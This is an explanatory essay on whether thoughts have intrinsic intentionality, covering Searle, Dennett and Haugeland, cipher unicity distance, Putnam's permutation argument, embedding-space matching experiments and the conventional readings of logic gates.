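# Thought content and the context-dependent meaning of bits and symbols: is there intrinsic intentionality?

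## What is the contrast between thoughts and symbols, and what is it meant to prove?

Intentionality is the philosophers' term for being about something, as a belief can be about icebergs. Thoughts have it, and so do sentences, maps and the memory of a computer that keeps track of a chess game. Philosophers of mind disagree over whether all these things have it in the same way. Many hold that a thought is about its object in its own right, while a symbol is about something only because people read it or use it that way. Some conclude from this contrast that a computer, which works with symbols, means nothing by them. Their opponents reject the contrast because they think thoughts depend on context for their meaning as much as symbols do.

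Two examples show why the contrast is appealing. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) ask what makes a row of ink marks, "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", about Napoleon. The usual answer is that the marks form a sentence in a language whose users have beliefs about Napoleon and wish to communicate them. In another language the same shapes could mean something else, or nothing. When someone silently thinks that Napoleon was exiled to Elba, whatever goes on in that person's brain resembles Napoleon no more than the ink does, but the thought doesn't seem to need a convention for reading it in order to be about Napoleon.

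The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin for aiming or stretching towards something, and it has no special connection to intending to act. An intention to go for a walk is an intentional state, but so are beliefs, hopes and regrets.

In both examples, the vehicle is the physical item that carries the meaning: ink in one case, presumably neural activity in the other. The content is what the vehicle represents as being the case, here that Napoleon was exiled to Elba, and it determines the conditions under which the sentence or thought is true. Reference is the relation to particular things, here a man and an island. One content can have many vehicles. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, points out that a single belief, such as the belief that it is raining, can be expressed by indefinitely many sentences in different languages. Its content, not any shape,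 makes it that belief.

Two expressions can also have the same reference but different contents. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, adapts an example from W. V. O. Quine. A renate is a creature with kidneys and a cordate is a creature with a heart, and as it happens the same animals are both. "Dolly is a renate" and "Dolly is a cordate" therefore concern the same sheep and the same class of animals, but they differ in content because having kidneys is not the same as having a heart. Speaks reports that most philosophers accept that two expressions with the same content must have the same reference. On this view, a name such as "Zeus" has a content but doesn't refer to anything.

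As "Zeus" illustrates, aboutness is an odd relation, if it is a relation at all. Nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist, but people have believed in Poseidon, and someone can want a two-ton diamond although there is none. The desire is not really about the idea of a diamond, because the person already has the idea. Dennett and Haugeland add that aboutness depends on how a thing is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man can hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

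### Brentano's thesis

The modern discussion goes back to the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano and his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* of 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* separates three theses in two paragraphs of that book. The first is that mental states such as loving, judging and hoping are directed at things other than themselves. The second is that the objects of these states have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence", which may mean that they exist in the mind, that they need not exist, or both. The third is that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental phenomena have it and nothing else does.

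Speaks considers the two halves of the last thesis separately. The first is that all mental states are about something. Pains and itches seem to be counterexamples, but a defender can answer that people feel a pain in some part of the body, so the pain may be about that part. The second is that only mental states are about something. This seems harder to defend, since words, maps and fuel gauges are also about things and are plainly not mental states.

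Brentano's defenders reply that words and gauges derive their aboutness from mental phenomena. On this amended thesis, only mental phenomena have aboutness that isn't explained by the aboutness of something else. The defenders then need an account of how words and gauges derive theirs. One well-developed proposal for language has two stages. First, what a speaker means by an utterance depends on the beliefs she intends to produce in her hearers through their recognising that intention. Second, what a sentence means in a community depends on what speakers there mean, or would mean, by using it. Critics object that people also use language in silent thought, where there is no hearer to influence.

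On the usual reading, Brentano also concluded that the mind cannot be physical, because no physical phenomenon has intentionality. Few philosophers now agree. One can hold that thoughts have meaning of their own and still think that this meaning can be explained. Jerry Fodor, for example, firmly believed that thoughts have such meaning, but he wrote that "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else", meaning something that a science could describe without the notion of aboutness.

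### Derived, original and intrinsic

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle compares three remarks about thirst. A person who says "I am thirsty" after a day without water reports a real mental state, a feeling that involves a desire to drink. Searle calls its aboutness intrinsic intentionality. A gardener who says that the lawn is thirsty speaks figuratively, because the lawn has no desires and is only in a condition that would make a person thirsty. Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality and insists that it is not a kind of intentionality at all. The third remark, that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty", is literally true, but the sentence gets its meaning from French speakers, so its intentionality is real but derived.

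Searle thinks everyone needs an "as-if" category for things that only behave as if they had mental states. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth, and he thinks anyone who doesn't distinguish this from really wanting something will end up finding minds everywhere. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, considers this unfair to Daniel Dennett, Searle's main opponent here. Dennett ascribes beliefs and desires only where simpler explanations are unhelpful, so he wouldn't ascribe them to a lectern, because physics explains well enough why it stays where it is.

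Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, distinguishes derived from original intentionality. On the view he describes, the tokens inside a computer have only borrowed meaning, as smoke signals and writing do, while genuine understanding has intentionality "in its own right". He then asks what having intentionality in this way could consist in. Setting magical answers aside, he thinks it must depend on having a suitable structure or suitable dispositions "relative to the environment".

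Original and intrinsic intentionality are different, though many discussions confuse them. A state's intentionality is original if it doesn't come from another mind's use or interpretation. It is intrinsic, in the strict sense, if the state's own make-up also fixes what it is about, whatever its surroundings or history. An example of Searle's, which he uses for a different purpose, shows how a property can be independent of interpretation without being intrinsic. The moon has its mass all by itself, but it is a satellite only in relation to the earth. It would still have been a satellite if no astronomer had ever lived.

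A thought might be about its object because of a relation between the two, just as the moon is a satellite because it orbits the Earth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* recounts a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. On a distant planet, the lakes hold a clear, drinkable liquid that the inhabitants call "water", but it is not H2O. Putnam concludes that their "water" thoughts are about that liquid and ours are about H2O, even if both groups would describe what they are thinking of in the same words. If he is right, the object of a thought about water depends partly on what is in the local lakes and not at all on an interpreter, so the thought has original intentionality but not intrinsic intentionality.

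Searle uses "intrinsic" in a looser sense than the strict one. He stipulates that it means real intentionality, as opposed to as-if or derived intentionality, and he says the distinction holds even for people who think that content involves relations to objects outside the mind, though he does not think so himself. His "intrinsic" therefore amounts to "original", which leaves open whether the thirst he describes is also intrinsic in the strict sense.

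### The argument against machines

Consider an encyclopedia. It contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it for their own use. Now suppose engineers load the text into a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user may feel that there is somebody at the other end, yet the device is still a tool and the meaning of its answers is still a by-product of what people do with it. The same seems to go for a chess program, some of whose states represent positions on the board. Dennett and Haugeland, who tell this story, call it a persuasive theme and "not really an argument". Turned into one, it has five steps:

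1. A symbol means something only relative to a context.
2. Some thoughts are about their objects without any context.
3. So those thoughts are not just symbols.
4. The states of a machine are just symbols.
5. So the states of a machine lack original intentionality.

The best-known source for the steps about symbols and machines is Searle's 1980 article, which introduced the Chinese room, where a man answers questions in Chinese by matching shapes he does not understand. Searle writes that a computer "has a syntax but no semantics", meaning that it operates on symbols by their form alone. When it prints "4" after someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", the numeral stands for four only for the people who program and use the machine. As for thoughts, Searle treats it as a plain fact in the later book that humans and some other animals get thirsty, see things and fear things, regardless of how anyone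 uses or describes them.

Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that brains are machines, and that an artifact with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. But he denies that running a program could ever be enough for thinking. His version of the fourth step is therefore about a machine only as a manipulator of symbols, and it leaves open what else the machine may be.

The argument also does not predict that machines will fail at any particular task. Haugeland classes it as a "hollow shell" objection, which holds that however well a machine performs, it lacks some further ingredient and so does not really understand. He contrasts this with the "poor substitute" objection, which holds that such machines will never perform that well. He compares the first to saying that no drink made from coal tar is wine, whatever it tastes like, and the second to saying that nobody can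 make coal tar taste like wine. A coal-tar drink that tasted like wine would refute only the second claim.

### The opposing argument

The rival argument begins from the same observation about symbols and extends it to thoughts:

1. All meaning depends on context, and the meaning of thoughts is no exception.
2. So nothing has intrinsic intentionality.
3. So machines lack nothing, in this respect, that human beings have.

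At the end of his article with Haugeland, Dennett, speaking for himself, illustrates the idea with a shopping list. The ink on the list has derived intentionality. If a shopper remembers the items instead, something in the brain stores them, and Dennett holds that it has "exactly the same status" as the ink. Jafarov recounts that Dennett also names a possible source of human intentionality. Natural selection built human beings as survival machines for their genes, so human purposes descend from the "purposes" of genes, which nobody takes literally.

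Dennett and Haugeland list Fodor, Searle, Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke among the believers in original intentionality. Those who reject it include Quine, Wilfrid Sellars, Donald Davidson, Ruth Millikan, Richard Rorty and, as of 1987, almost everyone in artificial intelligence.

### Three kinds of context

Both arguments rely on the word "context", which covers several different things.

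A symbol's meaning can depend on an interpreter. Haugeland imagines finding a machine that prints strings such as "=5=1÷". This string reads "9÷9=8" under one table for decoding the characters and "1+1=2" under another. The meaning changes with the table, even though the machine and everything around it stay the same.

Another is the thing's surroundings and history. Dennett describes a vending machine, built in the United States, that goes into a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. The owners ship it to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as U.S. quarters, so these coins put the machine into the same state. But in Panama, the American quarter counts as a slug. Dennett adds that the machine's history matters too. If the Panamanian drinks franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first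 one it accepts is a correct detection. If the machine turned up in Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing.

An item's meaning may also depend on the rest of the system it belongs to. Every pawn in a chess set can be a different figurine, and all of them are pawns because the rules allow them the same moves. Similarly, the meaning of a word or thought may change with the other words or thoughts it connects to.

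A philosopher can accept one of these kinds of dependence and reject another. Searle's claim that thirst is a plain fact rules out only dependence on an interpreter. Dennett and Haugeland count Burge among the believers in original intentionality, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also holds that context relates certain thoughts to the particular things they are about. The kinds of dependence can also combine. Moving the vending machine changes what its state means partly because its new owners have new purposes for it, whereas nobody's purposes play a part in Putnam's story about water.

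Dennett then replaces the machine with a person, Jones, who travels to a planet that has schmorses instead of horses. Only a trained biologist with special apparatus could tell the two animals apart. When Jones looks out of the window at a schmorse, he may wrongly believe he sees a horse or rightly believe he sees a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about which state he is in, even if nobody can find it out. Dennett thinks the same pragmatic rules of interpretation apply to Jones as to the vending machine on its first day in Panama, and that there is no deeper fact in either case.

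## How much meaning can be read off symbols alone?

Four bytes in a computer's memory might be 43 61 74 21, written in base sixteen. A text editor displays them as "Cat!" because it follows a convention on which 43 stands for "C", 61 for "a", 74 for "t" and 21 for an exclamation mark. A program that reads the same bytes as a whole number gets 1,130,460,193 if it treats the first byte as the most significant. Many processors use the opposite order and get 561,275,203.

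A third program may read the bytes as a floating-point number, a format for numbers with a fractional part. The first bit gives the sign, the next eight give a power of two, and the other 23 give a multiplier between one and two. The sign here is positive, the power of two is 128 and the multiplier is about 1.7614, so the bytes stand for about 225.45. An image program can read the same four bytes as amounts of red, green, blue and opacity on a scale from 0 to 255. The values 67, 97, 116 and 33 then give a dull slate blue that is almost transparent.

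Nothing in the bytes favours any of these readings. A file can carry a label specifying which convention to use, but the label also consists of bytes, which need a convention of their own. Once chosen, though, a convention limits how the bytes can be read, so someone who has settled on the text convention can't read them as "Dog!".

A cipher called the one-time pad removes that limit too. The sender and receiver share a pad, a random string of letters as long as the message. The sender moves each letter of the message forward through the alphabet by the number of places given by the matching letter of the pad. A means no places, B means one, and so on. Suppose someone intercepts QKXBVMZ. If the pad was QHCBIKV, the message is ADVANCE. If the pad was ZGEKRMG, it is RETREAT, and if the pad was BGKVBEM, it is PENGUIN. Every seven-letter string is the message under exactly one pad, and because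 the sender chose the pad at random, no pad is more likely than another. The interceptor learns only the length of the message. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy.

The secrecy depends on using each pad once. *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a textbook chapter, explains that two messages sent with the same pad reveal how they differ. Soviet senders reused pads, and codebreakers exploited the mistake in the VENONA project. Suppose the sender of QKXBVMZ uses the same pad again and the interceptor picks up JVPJORO. The pad that gave ADVANCE now gives TONIGHT. The pad that gave RETREAT gives KPLZXFI, and the pad that gave PENGUIN gives IPFONNC. The interceptor can rule out any pad that doesn't make sense of both messages, which leaves few candidates.

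### What a longer text rules out

Most texts are more like the reused pad than the fresh one. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter stands for another throughout the text. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to pair off the letters, and a three-letter string such as XQJ could be "cat", "dog" or "the". But people who solve such puzzles in newspapers hardly ever find two solutions. Haugeland and Dennett both rely on this fact, known as the cryptographer's constraint. If a reading makes sense of a long text, it is almost certainly the only one that does. One string from Haugeland's imaginary machine can be read as either of two equations, but it is much harder to find a second table that turns a thousand such strings into true equations.

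Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in the 1940s how long an enciphered text has to be before it has only one plausible solution. His calculation uses the redundancy of a language, roughly the amount of its text that a reader could have predicted. In English, for example, the "u" after a "q" adds almost no information. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry about 4.7 bits of information (log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7). In ordinary English text, a letter carries only about 1.5 bits. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy.

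Now consider a ciphertext of *r* letters. A wrong key turns it into something close to a random string, and the chance that a random string of that length happens to be English is about 2^(−3.2*r*). There are 2^88.4 possible keys. The number of wrong keys that nevertheless produce English is therefore about

2^(88.4 − 3.2*r*).

Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* defines the unicity distance of a cipher as the effective length of the key divided by the redundancy per letter. For a simple substitution cipher on English text, this is 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 27.6 letters. With only ten letters of ciphertext, around 10^17 keys are expected to produce meaningful English, so the text could mean almost anything. With twenty letters the expected number is about 22 million, and it falls to one at the unicity distance. At forty letters, the chance that even one wrong key works is about one in 800 billion.

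The figure of 28 letters, less than a line of print, is only an estimate. Pommerening also applies the formula to the shift cipher, in which every letter moves the same number of places, and gets 1.5 letters, where an earlier example had suggested about five. He suspects that the discrepancy comes from the approximations in the derivation, which are very inexact for short texts. *Information Theory* (2005), a course handout, takes into account that a message of 30 letters uses only about 14 different ones, so the rest of the key has no effect. Only about 59.5 bits of the key matter, and with a slightly lower figure for redundancy, 2.7 bits, the estimate falls to about 22 letters.

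With a one-time pad, however, a longer text never narrows down the possible messages. By the same arithmetic, each new letter adds 4.7 bits of new key and only 3.2 bits of redundancy.

A codebreaker needs more than a long enough text to recover its meaning. She has to know, or guess, that the marks are a message, that the message is in English and that the cipher is a substitution. The 3.2 bits are a fact about English, and nobody could find them by examining the ciphertext alone. A codebreaker who knew no language could not tell a right key from a wrong one, because no output would look more sensible to her than any other. The right key produces a sentence of English, which is another string of symbols, and she understands it because she already knew what English words mean.

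A long text greatly limits an interpreter's freedom to choose what it means, at least if the interpreter sticks to a simple kind of key. Reading it still requires the interpreter's knowledge. Dennett treats a unique reading as overwhelmingly probable but not guaranteed, and he composed a small crossword with two complete solutions to show that exceptions exist. Exceptions are easiest to find in systems with a symmetry, such as a logic gate, which can still be read consistently if someone swaps the values that its high and low voltages stand for.

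In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter asks how much of a message could be understood without shared knowledge. He imagines a record of Bach's music drifting through space until an alien civilisation finds it. Is the music in the record, or does the record only trigger it in listeners who already have the right equipment and the right kind of mind? Hofstadter separates three layers of a message. The frame message is that the object is a message, which the regular grooves might reveal. The outer message is how to decode it, for instance by running a needle along the groove at a certain speed. The inner message is what the sender wanted to convey, including the emotion in the music.

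The outer message raises a regress. If the instructions for decoding were themselves in code, the finders would need further instructions to decode them. Hofstadter thinks the regress stops because the way intelligent beings are built makes them respond to certain patterns without following instructions. If all intelligences respond in much the same way, he thinks it is reasonable to treat the meaning as belonging to the record. He contrasts Bach with a piece of chance music by John Cage, which depends for its interest on the history of Western music and would probably mean nothing to the finders.

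On Hofstadter's account, a record has meaning in much the same way that a poison is poisonous, by reliably affecting creatures of a certain constitution. This meaning doesn't depend on anyone's arbitrary choice, but it does depend on the listeners, so the claim is weaker than it may seem. The account also works better for music than for reference. A listener might respond to the pattern of a fugue from the fugue alone, but it is harder to see how anyone could find out from a sentence alone that one of its words refers to Leipzig.

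### Do relations among symbols fix reference?

A single sentence is only a small sample of a language, though. Someone who had every true sentence of a language, but no clue to what any of its words refer to, would still find a rich pattern in how the words are used. "Cat" would go with "purr" and "mouse", and "Leipzig" with "Bach" and "Saxony". Perhaps only one assignment of things to words would fit the whole pattern, just as only one key fits a long ciphertext. On this proposal, a symbol's meaning depends on the rest of the system instead of on an interpreter.

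The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection to ideas of this kind in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that physics reveals only the structure of the world. Suppose all we know is that there are three things and some relation that runs from the first to the second and from the second to the third. We then know only that there are at least three things, because such a relation exists for any three things, in any order. In the mathematician's sense, a relation is just a collection of pairs, so for a cat, a mat and a stove, the pairs cat–mat and mat–stove make up the required relation.

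In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers applies the point to language. Global descriptivism is the view that every word, apart from logical words such as "and" and "some", refers to whatever fits what speakers say using it. "Electron" refers to whatever plays the role that the theory of electrons describes, and the words in that description get their reference in the same way. No nonlogical word then has its reference fixed independently of the others. The whole theory amounts to the claim that there are some things and some relations with a certain pattern. Newman's point shows that this claim is nearly empty, because if there are enough things, countless assignments of referents to the words make it true.

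Hilary Putnam's permutation argument reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the correct interpretation and scrambling it. Suppose that the cat, the mat and the stove are all there is, that the cat is on the mat, and that the cat and the stove are warm. Now shift every reference along by one, from cat to mat, from mat to stove and from stove to cat:

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
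|---|---|---|
| "the cat" | the cat | the mat |
| "the mat" | the mat | the stove |
| "the stove" | the stove | the cat |
| "is on" | relates the cat to the mat | relates the mat to the stove |
| "is warm" | true of the cat and the stove | true of the mat and the cat |

"The cat is on the mat" is still true, because "is on" now relates the mat to the stove. "The stove is warm" is still true, because "is warm" now applies to the cat. "The mat is warm" is still false. The same method works for any number of objects, because each name now refers to the replacement for its old object, and a predicate applies to the replacement on the new reading exactly when it applied to the original on the old one. So a complete list of the true sentences is not enough to tell the two readings apart.

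A natural objection is that "is on" must stand for one thing being on another, and the mat isn't on the stove. Another is that "cat" must refer to whatever causes people to say "cat". Putnam answers that this is "just more theory". These objections add new sentences, with words such as "cause" and "refer", and we can use a permutation to reinterpret those words too.

David Lewis rejected this answer, and Chalmers agrees with him. The proposal was that a word refers to a thing because some relation really holds between them, not because speakers accept a sentence about causes. The relation can hold even if no speaker has a theory about it. Reinterpreting a sentence that states the proposal doesn't change the relation, just as reinterpreting the word "debt" doesn't reduce what anyone owes. Putnam's argument therefore shows that something other than the truth of our sentences must fix reference,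 without ruling out that something does.

Lewis's own proposal is naturalness. Some groups of things, such as samples of one chemical element, have a real unity in nature, while others, such as gold and fool's gold taken together, do not. Where several readings fit everything speakers say equally well, Lewis holds that the words refer to the more natural candidates. Being on something is a more natural relation than the shifted reading's arbitrary list of pairs, so the ordinary reading is the correct one on his view. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism, because natural kinds and properties seem to attract words.

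Chalmers thinks naturalness matters to reference but doubts that it does so independently of what speakers intend. If naturalness could overrule what well-informed, reflective speakers would say about a case, then "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, which is a simpler shape, and everyone would be wrong about where Europe's borders are. Hardly anyone would accept that. If naturalness can't overrule them, then it seems to matter only because speakers mean it to. They judge that "gold" refers to the element, and they care less about naturalness when they use a word like "Canberra".

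A defender of Lewis can make the weaker claim that naturalness only breaks ties. Chalmers replies that naturalness would then be needed only to settle the reference of the word "natural", after which speakers' own theories could settle the reference of other words. He prefers the view that a few basic expressions or concepts get their reference in some other way and most of the others get theirs through descriptions. He adds that any such theory must explain what connects a word with a description, and suggests that the word's role in inference does.

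The objection does not affect one advantage of Lewis's proposal, which is that it restricts which relations in the world count. Without such a restriction, Newman's objection is fatal to a theory that appeals to relations among symbols. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares the layout of words in language models with brain scans, uses this point in its defence. Newman's objection holds only if the claim is that *some* relation exists. If the relation is the same on both sides, a match is far from trivial, and Newman himself suggested this remedy.

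### Matching two maps without a key

Distance is a relation of this restricted kind. Two maps might show the same three unnamed towns, with one map rotated. If the distances between the towns are 30, 40 and 60 kilometres, only one way of matching the dots preserves them. If two of the distances are equal, two ways do, and if all three are equal, all six do. A unique match is more likely when there are more towns and their layout is less regular. The distances limit the possible matches, just as redundancy limits the possible readings of a coded message for a cryptographer.

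Neural networks offer a way to try this with something closer to meaning. Many turn a text or an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings lie close together. Two networks trained separately use different coordinates, so their numbers are not directly comparable. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, the layouts of their spaces become more alike because the networks are all modelling the same reality. If the hypothesis is right, it might be possible to match two spaces from their layouts alone, without any known pairs of corresponding items.

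Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for pairs of text models. They embedded a million short passages with one model and a different million with the other, then trained a translator called vec2vec on the two sets of embeddings. Training had four goals. A second network, trained to spot fakes, should be unable to tell the translator's outputs from real embeddings of the target model. An embedding should come out unchanged after passing through the shared space and back to its own model, and also after being translated to the other model and back. Passages that were close together before translation should stay close together afterwards.

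They then tested the translator on new passages, in batches of 8,192, by checking whether each translated embedding was closer to the right target than to any other. It was for 82 to 100 per cent of passages, depending on the pair of models. Without translation, results were near chance for models built on different base networks. For one pair, removing any one of several components cut the success rate from 91 per cent to zero. The translator also worked fairly well on tweets, but its success on medical records ranged from 1 to 100 per cent. For some pairs of models, an attacker with only a company's stolen embeddings could recover information about up to 80 per cent of its emails.

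Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, attempted the harder task of matching images with words. For each of ten categories, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes, they averaged the embeddings of many images and the embeddings of several phrases naming the category. This gave ten points in an image space and ten in a text space. They then looked for the pairing, out of 3,628,800 possibilities, that best preserved the distances between points within each space. Guessing would get 10 per cent of the pairs right on average. Most image models did better, and the best reached 80 per cent on one set of pictures and 100 per cent on another.

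Schnaus and colleagues also tested larger subsets of categories, chosen because they were likely to match well, and accuracy fell as the subsets grew. They used the true pairing to choose these subsets, so the results show that good subsets exist, not that anyone could find them without knowing the true pairing. They also mention the symmetry problem that the three towns illustrate, and concepts such as freedom of speech that hardly appear in pictures.

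In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) dropped the averaging over categories and matched individual images to individual captions, after fitting their method on images and captions that did not belong together. They measured the share of items that the method ranked above the true match, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average across 21 pairs of models was 0.154, while a model trained on 400 million captioned images scores 0.0006. The method could tell kinds of scene apart but usually missed the details. Vec2vec was generally close to chance on this task. Even on text models, where it had done so well before, its average error in their tests was 0.41, against practically zero for the new method. Its earlier results may have been better partly because Jha and colleagues kept the best of several unstable training runs. The 2026 paper reports averages,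 because without any known pairs nobody can tell which run is the best.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that more context helps. When they matched one image model to one text model at a time, 68 of 105 attempts failed, meaning the error was above 0.05. When they instead combined seven image encoders into one space and three text encoders into another, then matched the two spaces, none of the 105 failed, and the average error fell from 0.1457 to 0.0099. The method used no information about which image went with which text, but it did use information about which embeddings from different image models came from the same image. This is similar to the extra information a codebreaker gets from a second message encrypted with the same pad.

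Critics dispute how much structure images and texts share. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, re-examined the measure behind the original hypothesis. It takes an item's ten nearest neighbours in the image space and its ten nearest in the text space and calculates the proportion they share. This overlap fell from 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 items to 0.008 in one of 15 million. In the small collection, a picture of a car has few other cars near it, so the same ones appear in both sets of neighbours. In the large one, the nearest images can be of cars in the same pose while the nearest captions describe cars of the same make. An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would produce, but Koepke and colleagues argue that a shared representation would produce agreement at every level of detail, whereas they find agreement about broad categories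 and little within them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute part of this dispute to measures with different requirements. They rank the criteria from weak to strong. The claim that models converge concerns the strongest criterion, but the evidence for it, overlap between neighbours, is near the weak end.

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models, even a perfect match, cannot settle what either of them represents. Suppose a state of a network usually occurs when there is a dog in the picture, but also when there is a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and misrepresent the horse, or it might represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. This is Fodor's disjunction problem. A second network with the same layout has a state that responds to the same things, so the same question arises for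 it.

The experiments therefore answer half of Newman's objection. The match between two embedding spaces isn't trivial, because the experimenters fixed the relation in advance and the match could have failed, as it often did where the layouts differed. This is evidence that relations among symbols contain a lot of information about which symbol in one space corresponds to which in the other.

They don't answer the other half, because in each case the second map was connected to the world before the matching. Jha and colleagues assume an attacker who knows that the hidden documents are in English and can feed any text she likes into the second model. She can therefore read the second map, and the translation lets her read the first. In the experiments with images, the embeddings come from photographs, and a photograph of a cat exists because a cat was in front of a camera. Matching a point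 in the text space to such a photograph connects the point to cats only because the photograph was already connected to one.

Following Putnam's permutation argument, suppose that the points near "cat" in the text space and the points for photographs of cats both stand for mats. Every distance in both spaces and every experimental score stays the same. Only something outside the two layouts, such as what the camera was pointing at, makes this reading wrong, so meaning would depend on surroundings. Whether the meaning of a language model's words depends on surroundings in the same way is a separate question, since text also has a causal history that involves cats.

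### Four ways for a mark to mean something

So far we have used "meaning" for bytes, ciphertexts, sentences and embeddings, as if they all had the same thing in different amounts. Horst (1996) argues in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* that this habit causes much of the confusion about minds and computers. He starts by distinguishing four things people might be claiming when they say what a mark means.

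Suppose a German chemist writes "Gift" on a bottle, and an English visitor finds it. By convention, the word means poison in German. The chemist also intended it to mean poison, though she could have intended something else if she had been writing in English. The visitor takes the label to mean that the bottle is a present, which is the mark's meaning as he actually reads it. Someone could also make up a convention in which the mark stands for Leipzig or the number 12, so it could be read as meaning those things too.

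The four senses also differ in other examples. A ciphertext from a one-time pad can mean any message of its length in the last sense, though its author meant only one. The four bytes mean "Cat!" by a convention of text editors even if no one ever opens the file. In the last sense, every mark means everything, so a mark's meaning in that sense isn't intrinsic to it. The cryptographer's constraint concerns the convention and the author's intention, both of which a codebreaker can discover.

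In Horst's view, all four are facts about people: the conventions they keep, what they intend, or how they do or could interpret something. He concludes that when we say a thought means something, we must be attributing a different property to it. A thought of Paris doesn't get its meaning from a community's agreement to use it that way, or from the thinker first having the thought and then intending it to stand for Paris. That intention would itself be a thought about Paris, and would need explaining in turn.

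Horst considers the common phrase "derived intentionality" ambiguous. It might mean that thoughts *cause* marks to have meaning, as a fire makes a poker hot. In that case the mark and the thought have the same property, just as the poker and the fire are both hot. Or it might mean that a mark's having meaning *consists in* certain facts about what people think and do, in which case the mark and the thought don't have the same property. Horst's main target is the computational theory of mind, on which thoughts are relations to symbols in the brain and their meaning is explained by the meaning of those symbols. If symbols have meaning only in the sense that involves people's conventions and intentions, that explanation is circular.

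Defenders of the computational theory can reply that they use "symbol" in a technical sense, for a state with a certain causal role, and not for a conventional mark in the brain. They must still explain what gives such a state its content. Horst can accept this reply, but then the familiar examples of words and numerals no longer make the theory more plausible, because they have a different kind of meaning. In a 2011 preface, he adds that he wished he had said more about useful roles for other notions of representation in cognitive science. His objection applies to one explanation of the content of thoughts and does not rule out others.

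The properties could also be different but related. "Healthy" picks out different properties in a person and a diet, but the two uses are connected because a healthy diet is one that keeps people healthy. Similarly, perhaps a sentence is about Paris in a sense that we explain through thoughts about Paris. This would preserve the contrast between thoughts and marks without implying that marks have a weaker form of what thoughts have.

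Either way, the argument against machines has a problem at its fourth step, which says that a machine's states are just symbols. The bytes for "Cat!" have their meaning by convention, but a thing with conventional meaning can also have intrinsic meaning. Suppose a sailor is thinking about her dinner while holding two flags in the semaphore position for R. She stands for that letter because of a naval convention. If someone changed the code, she would stand for a different letter, but she would still be thinking about her dinner.

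## Do a machine's physical states settle what it computes?

The sailor's flags stand for R only by convention, and perhaps a computer computes only by convention too. The simplest test case is a logic gate, one of the small circuits that make up digital computers. Suppose a gate has two input wires and one output wire, each either high (5 volts) or low (0 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. What the gate computes depends on which voltage we take to stand for 1 ("true") and which for 0 ("false").

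| Input voltages | Output voltage | High is 1 on every wire | High is 0 on every wire | High is 1 on the inputs, 0 on the output | High is 0 on the inputs, 1 on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 1 | 1, 1 → 0 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 1 |
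| **Function** | | AND | OR | NAND | NOR |

AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one of them is. NAND reverses AND's output, and NOR reverses OR's. The voltages are the same under all four conventions, and no measurement of the gate could show that one convention is right.

There are sixteen possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, though, and relabelling can't make the gate compute all of them. Relabelling an input wire only reorders the rows, and relabelling the output wire flips all four results, so one row will always have a different result from the other three. Only eight of the sixteen functions have this pattern. "Exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, has two results of each kind, so no choice of labels will make this gate compute it.

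Some circuits compute the same function even if we swap all the labels. A full adder takes three binary digits and gives their total as a two-digit binary number. Suppose two of its inputs are high and one is low. If high means 1, the circuit adds 1, 1 and 0 and gets 10, which is binary for two. If high means 0, it adds 0, 0 and 1 and gets 01, which is one. Swapping the labels changes a total of *t* to 3 − *t* in both the inputs and the answer, so the circuit adds correctly under either labeling.

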